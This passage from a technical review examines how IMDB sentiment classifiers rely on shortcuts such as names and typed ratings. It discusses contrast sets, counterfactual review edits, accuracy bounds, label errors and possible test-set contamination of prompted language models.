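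They also advise against consulting a model while editing, because the edits would then target that model's mistakes. MiCE instead keeps editing a review until a given classifier changes its prediction.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. The IMDB set has 488 edited reviews, each paired with its original. In one pair, the original reviewer complains that a director called Park has achieved very little, and that the film has plenty of jokes but fails to connect with its audience. In the edited version, Park's effort has paid off, the jokes are hilarious and the film connects deeply with its audience. The director's name is in both versions, so a classifier that relied only on the name would give both the same label.

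A BERT classifier got 93.8% right on the original IMDB test and 84.2% on the edited reviews. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model is right about every version:

consistency = (number of sets with no errors) / (number of sets)

BERT's consistency was 77.8%, so it made at least one error in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost the same figure, 22.0%. This means that BERT hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. (The sum should be at least 22.2%, so the accuracy on originals may come from a slightly different set of reviews.)

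The two versions have opposite labels, so a model that is wrong about only one of them must have given both the same label. So BERT's prediction stayed the same in roughly 22% of the pairs, even though the opinion had reversed. This measures the problem more directly than the fall in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether names, leftover opinion words or misread edits were responsible.

People classified the edited reviews about as accurately as the originals. The researchers tested themselves on at least 100 originals and their edited versions, with nobody judging their own edits. They got 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited reviews right. BERT was about as accurate as people on the originals but about ten points less accurate than people on the edited versions.

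IMDB was still one of the easier cases, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that existing models already captured sentiment relatively well. On DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic over a passage, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was only 39.0%. They also point out that contrast sets can only reveal faults, since a model can pass every edited example and still fail on an edit the set doesn't include.

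BERT lost more accuracy on the experts' revisions than on the crowd workers' revisions, where a model trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 88.3%. The experts' edits may have been subtler, but the two models were trained differently, and a four-point difference on 488 reviews could be partly due to chance. The measurements date from 2019 and 2020, so they can't establish how well current models recognize a reversed opinion.

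### Traces of the editing

Edited reviews may also differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to the opinion expressed. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell originals from revisions. The linear model was right 67.4% of the time and BERT 77.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, reached about 80% with a different network, and reported in a later version of the paper that the experts' contrast sets are also relatively easy to recognise.

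When a model trained on original reviews does badly on revised ones, unfamiliar wording could be part of the reason. People had no such difficulty with the experts' revisions, but they have read far more varied prose than a classifier trained on 1,707 reviews.

A network trained on both original and revised reviews may do well because it has learned to treat them differently. It could associate "horror" with negative sentiment in reviews that read like originals and with positive sentiment in reviews that read like revisions. A linear model can't do this because it has one weight per word, but BERT can. The 77.3% shows that BERT could often recognise a revision. Kaushik and colleagues raised this concern but didn't test whether BERT used this information when predicting sentiment.

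The revisions also appear to contain strong cues of their own. With the same number of training reviews, the linear model got 91.2% when trained and tested on revisions, compared with 80.0% when trained and tested on originals. The words that editors added most often included "bad" when making a review negative and "great", "good", "best" and "amazing" when making one positive. An editor with five minutes to reverse a review will tend to choose obvious words, which a classifier can learn easily.

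Schmaltz tested whether the benefit of training on revisions depends on pairing each revision with its original. He trained one model on about 1,700 originals and their revisions, and another on the same revisions and an equal number of originals unrelated to them. The pairs gave a modest advantage in some settings, but a noticeable part of the reported gain also occurred without them. Schmaltz attributes this part to the different language of the revisions.

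Another explanation for that part of the gain is that revisions reverse the correlation between "horror" and the label even when their originals are missing. If the word is correlated with negative labels in one group of reviews and equally correlated with positive labels in another, combining the groups cancels the correlation, whether or not the revisions are paired with their originals. The experiment shows that pairing matters less than it seemed, but it doesn't separate the effect of new wording from the effect of cancelled correlations.

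### Opinion words that editors leave alone

The cancellation that removes "horror" can remove genuine words too. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, demonstrated this with a simple linear model. Suppose a feature has an average value of +m in positive originals and −m in negative ones. If editors reverse the label and leave the feature alone, it averages −m in the positive revisions. Across all positive texts, its average is then

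½(+m) + ½(−m) = 0

The average for negative texts is also zero, so the feature is no longer correlated with the label. The same calculation applies to "horror" and to a word of praise that the editors happened not to change. Joshi and He prove that if the edits cover too few of the genuine features, a model trained with the revised reviews can do worse than one trained without them.

IMDB editors did leave such words alone. When two people revised the same review, they both changed, on average, only 25.5% of the places that at least one of them changed. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for those of more than 300. Each editor reversed the review's opinion without touching most of the words the other had changed, many of which presumably expressed that opinion. In one pair that Schmaltz prints, the favourable version urges people to see the film but still includes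 the complaint "Implausible plot."

Joshi and He used sentence pairs from SNLI and questions about a passage, not reviews. They sorted the edits by type, such as inserting words or changing a negation, and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. For SNLI, they compared training on 700 original pairs and their 700 revisions with training on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on changed negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. With the amount of data held fixed, models trained on more types of edit did better on MNLI, the other collection of sentence pairs.

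The revisions also strengthened an existing shortcut. In SNLI, a second sentence with "no" or "not" usually contradicts the first, and this was true even more often in the revisions. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training data to 55.7% with revisions.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reached a similar conclusion. Revisions improved results on other data, but no more than the same amount of ordinary data did, and they sometimes made models less robust. Joshi and He found that revisions helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and that a stronger pretrained model benefited less. On MNLI, training on revisions instead of ordinary pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

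These results suggest another explanation for a small loss of accuracy on IMDB. BERT, trained on about 3,400 reviews, was 90.2% accurate on original reviews when all its training reviews were originals and 88.5% accurate when half were revisions. Kaushik and colleagues say such losses may result from giving up spurious associations. Part of the loss may instead come from giving up words that do convey sentiment but that the editors didn't change. The difference is only eight reviews, so it could also be chance.

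BERT's 95.1% on revisions may partly reflect similarities in how the crowd workers wrote the training and test revisions. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compares their revisions with machine-written ones that depart further from the original text. Training on the machine-written revisions gave better results on most other collections, while training on the crowd workers' revisions gave better results on revisions by people. The suggested reason is that human-written training and test revisions resemble each other.

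### Removing a word and keeping the opinion

Ravuru and Srivastava published a procedure in August 2026 in which the language model GPT-4o proposes patterns from unlabelled training texts and provides a short piece of code to detect each pattern. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label, and a second test on held-out texts confirms them. Ten patterns remained for IMDB.

The researchers next look for signs that the classifier uses a pattern. For a pattern tied to positive reviews, such as "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", they take negative reviews that contain it and check whether BERT labels these positive more often than when the pattern is absent.

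GPT-4o then rewrites reviews to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the meaning is the same. For each review, the effect is the change in the probability of the label tied to the pattern:

Δp = p(label | edited review) − p(label | original review)

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the average Δp is below −0.03 and statistically significant. If BERT's average probability of a positive label were 0.95 for reviews with "superb", it would have to fall below 0.92 after the edit.

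By this standard, BERT exploited none of the eight IMDB patterns they could test (the average Δp was −0.0067). But all eight had passed the earlier check, so BERT made more errors of the expected kind when the words were present. A likely reason is that a negative review containing "superb" praises some part of the film, and the praise remains after GPT-4o rewords it. Comparing error rates without editing the reviews, as Zhou's group did for reviews that discuss music, can therefore make a model appear to use a shortcut when it doesn't.

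The null result doesn't extend to names, genres or typed ratings, because nine of the ten patterns are lists of plain opinion words. The tenth is supposed to mark reviews that contain "favorite" and a negation, but its code matches the letters "no" anywhere, including inside "know" or "another", so it marks almost any review with "favorite".

When an opinion word such as "superb" is replaced, BERT's prediction should hardly change if it interprets the replacement correctly, however much it had relied on "superb" before. Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected the null result because sentiment words are what the task measures. But in their appendix they also describe these as correlations that "models have learned to ignore", which the null result doesn't show.

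Measuring the change in probability also makes effects look small when the model is very confident. If the raw score in favour of "positive" falls from 6 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.993. Long IMDB reviews with many opinion words could easily produce scores this high, so an average change of −0.0067 in probability may correspond to a larger change in the raw score.

Ravuru and Srivastava then tried to reduce BERT's dependence on the eight patterns anyway. They retrained its last layer on groups of reviews in which each pattern was equally common under both labels, and accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 91.85%. Another method, which erases the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to the patterns, lowered accuracy to 72.22%. BERT evidently depends on what these words have in common, although it can still classify reviews well without any particular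 one.

The sentiment results come from a single run of BERT. For MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava ran BERT and RoBERTa three times each, and the choice of model mattered, because RoBERTa did not use three patterns that BERT used in every run. A person checked 100 of the edited texts from MNLI and a collection of online comments and found that 94 had kept their correct label, but this check did not cover IMDB, so the quality of the IMDB edits is less certain.

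The editing steps don't depend on who proposed the patterns, so they could also work for a list of directors' names. Swapping one name for another doesn't require a synonym to keep the reviewer's opinion the same. If the probability didn't change, that would be much better evidence that BERT ignores the name than the existing result is that it ignores "superb".

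## What the findings mean for benchmark accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 93% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, and edits to the reviews show that it uses ratings typed in the text. Three questions then need different evidence: how much the ratings contribute to the 93%, whether the classifier would do as well on other text, and whether a classifier that scores 94% is really better. A shortcut can add almost nothing to the test score and still cause many errors on other text. If every classifier uses the same shortcut, the shortcut can raise all their scores without changing their ranking.

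### How much of the score a cue can explain

Removing a cue from the test reviews affects accuracy only if it changes predictions. If the cue occurs in a share r of the reviews, and removing it flips a share q of the predictions on those reviews, then

|change in accuracy| ≤ r × q

The actual change is usually smaller because some flips correct mistakes. If q₋ is the share of predictions that become wrong and q₊ the share that become right, then q = q₋ + q₊ and accuracy falls by r(q₋ − q₊).

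*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* found typed ratings in at least 12% of IMDB reviews (r), and the edits by Pezeshkpour and colleagues flipped the prediction for 9% of such reviews (q). If r is 12%, removing the ratings would flip about 270 of the 25,000 test predictions, changing accuracy by at most about 1.1 points. If seven of every nine flips made a prediction wrong and the other two made one right, accuracy would fall by 0.6 points.

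Both inputs are uncertain. With only 100 edited reviews, the flip rate q could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%, which puts the limit between 0.5 and 1.9 points. The search for ratings also missed some phrasings. If 20% of reviews contained a rating, the limit would be 1.8 points at the measured flip rate. Even 1.9 points is a small part of the 43 points between a 93% score and guessing.

Reversing the ratings flipped 34% of predictions, so reversing every typed rating in the test set while keeping the labels could lower accuracy by at most about 4.1 points (0.12 × 0.34). Typed ratings in real reviews rarely contradict the labels, because each label comes from the same reviewer's score. The 34% therefore measures how much the classifier relies on ratings, not how much they contribute to its test score. The nonsense tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted are an extreme case, since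 ordinary reviews never contain them and they therefore contribute nothing to accuracy on those reviews.

For rare cues, the share of reviews containing the cue (r) limits how much removing it can change accuracy, even if nobody has measured how often removal flips a prediction (q). Friedman and colleagues found one group of names, including Steven Seagal's, in 174 IMDB reviews, and another, including James Stewart's, in 751. If these names are about as common among the 25,000 test reviews, removing the first group can change accuracy by at most 0.7 points and the second by at most 3.0, even if the prediction flips for every review containing them. With the 9% flip rate for ratings, the limits would be 0.06 and 0.27 points. This doesn't help with food on Yelp, because so many reviews discuss it that the limit depends almost entirely on q.

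### Why the limits don't add up

The sum of r × q over all suspect words can be lower or higher than their combined effect. Suppose a bag-of-words model scores a review whose opinion words contribute −0.2 and which mentions two actors, each contributing +0.4, for a total of +0.6. Removing either name leaves +0.2, so the prediction doesn't change, but removing both leaves −0.2 and flips it. This review would not be counted in the sum of the separate effects.

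If the opinion words contributed −0.5 instead, the total would be +0.3 and removing either name would flip the prediction, so the sum would count the same review twice.

The first problem may well occur in practice. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues edited the ratings, the probability of the originally predicted label also fell, so a cue can weaken a prediction without flipping it. Researchers should remove all the suspect words together, with r as the share of reviews that contain at least one of them and q as the share of those reviews whose predictions flip. But deleting many words makes a review less natural, which may itself cause some flips.

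### Retraining without the cue

The limit applies to a finished classifier. If researchers instead remove a cue from the training reviews and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use other words, and its accuracy could rise or fall. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can fall even when the removed cue contains no information beyond what the genuine words provide.

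They consider a linear model with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly, and they assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. One example has two genuine features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

In a film review, z₁ could be the writer's opinion of the acting and z₂ the opinion of the script. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which reduces the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 1.5, the model has nearly the right weight for the script, even though the training example contained no opinion of the script. If α is −1, the model would be more accurate without s. The spurious feature helps whenever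 α is between 0 and 4.

Khani and Liang also show that removing the spurious feature can raise the error even when the feature and the label are unrelated in both training and test data, so balancing a dataset doesn't guarantee that removal is harmless.

Similar effects appear in real data, though in comments rather than reviews. A logistic regression trained on 500 labelled comments identified toxic ones with 90.1% accuracy when it had access to identity words such as "gay" and "straight", and 89.0% when a placeholder replaced them. Some of this loss occurs because a comment can be toxic about one group and harmless about another. But the classifier that used identity words depended on them heavily, even though they added only about one point to its ordinary accuracy. Its accuracy was 74.9% when a prediction counted as correct only if it stayed correct for every identity word.

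In a second experiment, Khani and Liang had a network name the left digit in pairs of handwritten digits. The two digits matched in 90% of the pairs, and the network received the name of the right-hand digit as an extra input. Leaving out that input lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% but raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%. Wang and Culotta found a similar trade-off when they removed spurious words from sentences from film reviews.

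The overall loss in accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang used only 1,000 labelled pairs, while IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and Yelp 560,000, so the effect they found may be weaker on those datasets. Still, a small fall in accuracy after debiasing, like the 0.2 points in Ravuru and Srivastava's IMDB test, doesn't measure how much the shortcuts had contributed.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. In another case, the only training example contains two spurious features, and each gets a weight of ⅔. Removing one raises the other's weight to 1. A sentiment classifier trained without directors' names might likewise rely more on actors' names or film titles.

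### Training on IMDB and testing on other reviews

Researchers can check whether a benchmark score predicts accuracy on other text by training a classifier on IMDB and testing it on other datasets. Adding revised reviews to the training data should improve accuracy on new text if the revisions weaken spurious correlations and those correlations cause errors there. Three studies have tested this.

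*NeuroCounterfactuals* trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentence-level examples from IMDB reviews, then added either the crowd workers' revisions from Kaushik and colleagues or revisions written by GPT-2. GPT-2 continued from each original's first word or longest neutral opening, and had to express the opposite sentiment while mentioning the same things. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, averaged over 30 training runs.

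| Training data | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 93.22 | 94.71 | 90.35 | 90.30 | 77.94 |
| With crowd workers' revisions | 92.63 | 93.94 | 91.96 | 89.73 | 81.28 |
| With machine revisions, from first word | 92.60 | 95.01 | 92.32 | 92.63 | 77.98 |
| With machine revisions, from neutral opening | 92.66 | 94.51 | 92.24 | 92.27 | 78.80 |

Even without revisions, the classifier did better on Yelp than on IMDB. Harkare and colleagues' IMDB classifier likewise did slightly better on Amazon reviews than on IMDB. The crowd workers' revisions raised accuracy on Amazon reviews and tweets but lowered it slightly on IMDB, Yelp and SST-2.

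Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, kept the training set at about 3,400 reviews by replacing half the originals with revisions. They also tested a contrastive objective to keep the classifier from neglecting words that the editors left unchanged, the problem that Joshi and He described. The objective moves the network's representations of reviews with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart. It also compares unrelated reviews, which differ in more than the edited words.

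| Classifier and training data | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, originals only | 90.15 | 91.03 | 86.38 | 82.59 | 81.66 |
| BERT, half revisions | 88.16 | 89.94 | 86.40 | 85.74 | 83.29 |
| BERT, half revisions, contrastive | 89.63 | 91.78 | 86.79 | 86.81 | 85.27 |
| RoBERTa, originals only | 92.68 | 94.00 | 87.08 | 86.04 | 81.43 |
| RoBERTa, half revisions | 90.12 | 92.18 | 88.50 | 86.48 | 83.43 |
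| RoBERTa, half revisions, contrastive | 91.74 | 93.35 | 89.60 | 88.61 | 87.90 |

The revisions again lowered accuracy on Yelp, and the contrastive objective restored it for BERT but not for RoBERTa. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are distributed much like IMDB reviews. If so, Yelp is a poor test of the harm that IMDB shortcuts do, because reviewers' habits common to both sites, such as writing the rating in the review, would still help a classifier there.

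Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) report more favourable results in *CORE*. They used GPT-3 to revise the same IMDB reviews that the crowd workers had revised, giving it words from retrieved sentences of the opposite sentiment. Adding these revisions to the IMDB training data raised accuracy from 90.04% to 92.01% on Yelp and from 84.63% to 90.82% on SST-2. Accuracy on IMDB hardly changed, going from 90.98% to 91.18%. The crowd workers' revisions also helped on Yelp in this study, raising accuracy to 91.31%.

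### Shortcuts and unfamiliar words

A classifier trained on film reviews can misclassify a complaint about burgers because it treats "burgers" as a positive word, or because it never learned that "soggy" is a negative one. Only the first error comes from a spurious correlation, but both lower accuracy on Yelp by the same amount.

The scores suggest that film-related shortcuts aren't the main cause of the losses. "Spielberg" can still help a classifier on SST-2, which also comes from film reviews, but the name is mostly absent from Yelp. Yet in all three studies, classifiers trained only on original IMDB reviews did worse on SST-2 than on Yelp. A likely reason is that SST-2 examples are single sentences, which contain fewer opinion words than full reviews. Among these classifiers, the one trained on single sentences had the highest SST-2 score, although the studies differed in other ways too.

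The gains from revisions are just as hard to explain. Dixit and colleagues retrieved sentences from a collection of about 8 million that included Yelp reviews, so their revisions could have helped the classifier learn restaurant vocabulary. That can't fully explain the gains, because GPT-3 revisions made without retrieved words led to slightly higher accuracy on Yelp, at 92.31%. However, adding the retrieved sentences unedited raised SST-2 accuracy to 88.30%, about as much as the crowd workers' revisions did. These sentences, which weren't close revisions of the originals, lowered accuracy on the experts' contrast sets from 81.35% to 79.30%. New text can evidently improve accuracy on other datasets without making a classifier better at recognizing when an edit has changed a review's opinion.

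The machine revisions in *NeuroCounterfactuals* raise a similar doubt. The GPT-2 models that wrote them had been tuned on SST-2, including its test sentences, so the revisions may resemble SST-2 in style. The researchers consider it unlikely that the classifier saw SST-2 text directly. When they checked 50 neutral-opening revisions, only about half had changed the sentiment. Training on these revisions still improved accuracy on SST-2 and Amazon, which would be surprising if the benefit came only from correctly reversed correlations.

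Editing the new reviews would separate the two causes. If replacing "burgers" with "sandwiches" or "dishes" corrects the classification of a complaint, the word was probably a shortcut, although the classifier might treat other foods the same way. If replacing "soggy" with "terrible" corrects it, the problem was vocabulary. Training a classifier on the new collection shows how much accuracy could improve in total. Liusie and colleagues report that BERT reached 97.6% on Yelp after training on Yelp reviews, so the RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB sentences was about 3 points short for all reasons combined.

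### Whether the scores rank models correctly

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues can also be used to check whether models rank in the same order on different datasets. When trained only on original reviews, RoBERTa reached 92.7% accuracy on IMDB, BERT 90.2%, and a smaller network designed to compare sentences 87.6%. The order was the same on Yelp, Amazon and SST-2. It was reversed on tweets, where RoBERTa reached 81.4%, BERT 81.7% and the smaller network 84.0%, although RoBERTa's results on tweets varied a good deal between runs.

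IMDB accuracy was a worse guide to the choice of training data than to the choice of network. All three networks scored higher on IMDB and Yelp when trained on originals alone than when trained on a mixture of originals and revisions. The mixture gave higher scores on SST-2, tweets and Amazon, though for BERT the difference on Amazon was negligible. Someone who chose a network by its IMDB score would have chosen well for other reviews, but someone who used the score to decide whether to add revisions would have rejected a method that helped on three of the four other collections.

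Shortcuts are most likely to change a ranking when the scores are close. If one classifier uses ratings typed in the reviews and another doesn't, removing the ratings could lower the first one's accuracy by about a point and reverse a half-point lead. Chance matters less on the full test set of 25,000 reviews, where the margin of error for a classifier with 95% accuracy is about 0.3 points either way.

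### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some test labels don't match the text, which affects scores about as much as typed ratings could. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such labels in ten datasets. For IMDB, they used a simple text classifier to flag 1,310 test reviews whose labels looked doubtful, then showed each to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this rule, 725 labels, or 2.9% of the test set, were wrong.

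Most of these 725 reviews are better described as ambiguous than mislabeled. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of them, and no label won a majority for the other 552. Because the labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, some may seem wrong only to someone judging the text alone.

A reader who agreed with the workers' majority on the 173 reviews, guessed on the 552 and matched the labels on the rest would score about 98.2%. The real ceiling may be lower, because the workers checked only the flagged reviews. RoBERTa had reached 95.9% by 2020, so the differences between strong classifiers are now small and depend partly on doubtful labels. The experts who tested themselves on IMDB for the contrast sets scored 94.3%. A classifier that beats them may interpret the text more accurately, or it may have learned habits of IMDB reviewers that predict the star rating but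 don't affect how positive or negative the text sounds.

Northcutt and colleagues used two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, to test whether label errors affect model rankings. Correcting the labels left the rankings unchanged. But on the mislabelled images, larger models agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and with the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet, a small network would overtake a larger one of the same design if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points. On IMDB, only 0.7% of reviews are mislabelled, not counting ambiguous ones. Northcutt and colleagues didn't include Yelp in their ten datasets, but they estimated that 3.9% of labels in a collection of Amazon reviews were wrong.

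### Prompted models and reviews they may have seen

Many people now classify reviews by prompting a large language model instead of training a classifier. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IMDB, SST-2 and two topic datasets. The prompts contained either instructions alone or instructions with a few examples. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often more accurate, and they cost a tenth to a hundredth as much to run. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A survey, *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), describes an earlier evaluation in which prompted models did satisfactorily on simple sentiment tasks but were less accurate than small fine-tuned models on complex ones.

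Fine-tuned classifiers in 2026 studies score about the same as those from several years ago, mainly because researchers still use the same networks. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT scores 92% on IMDB.

Part of a fine-tuned network's advantage over a prompted model on IMDB could come from shortcuts. The fine-tuned network is trained on 25,000 labelled reviews, including any artefacts they contain, while the prompted model is given at most a few of those reviews. Comparing the two on IMDB alone can't show whether the advantage comes from better recognition of opinions or from patterns specific to the website.

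A prompted model can still share some of the shortcuts. It has presumably read enough to know what "4/10" means, and it may associate famous directors with praise. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found that language models tend to make errors on the same inputs, and that choosing the most accurate ones for a joint decision did worse on IMDB than a method that takes the overlap into account. They also calculate how far combining models can help. If every model has accuracy α and the hidden variables behind any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error of even an unlimited number of models can't fall below

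Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.95 and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 1%. Shared shortcuts could produce such a correlation, but so could wrong labels, which count as errors for every model that reads those reviews correctly.

The pretraining data of language models may also include the test reviews. The reviews have been public for well over a decade, and IMDB shows many of them next to the writer's star rating, so a model could have memorized the labels. Maas and colleagues kept the films in the training and test sets separate, but pretraining weakens this precaution. The pretraining data may cover the reputation of every film in the test set, so a model could predict the label from the title alone.

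Editing reviews can test for both problems because it requires only the model's predictions. Replacing a title or a director's name shows whether the model uses the film's reputation. Reversing the opinion in a review makes a remembered label wrong, so a model that relied on memory would do much worse on the revised review. The crowd workers' and experts' revisions have also been public for years, so new revisions would make a better test.
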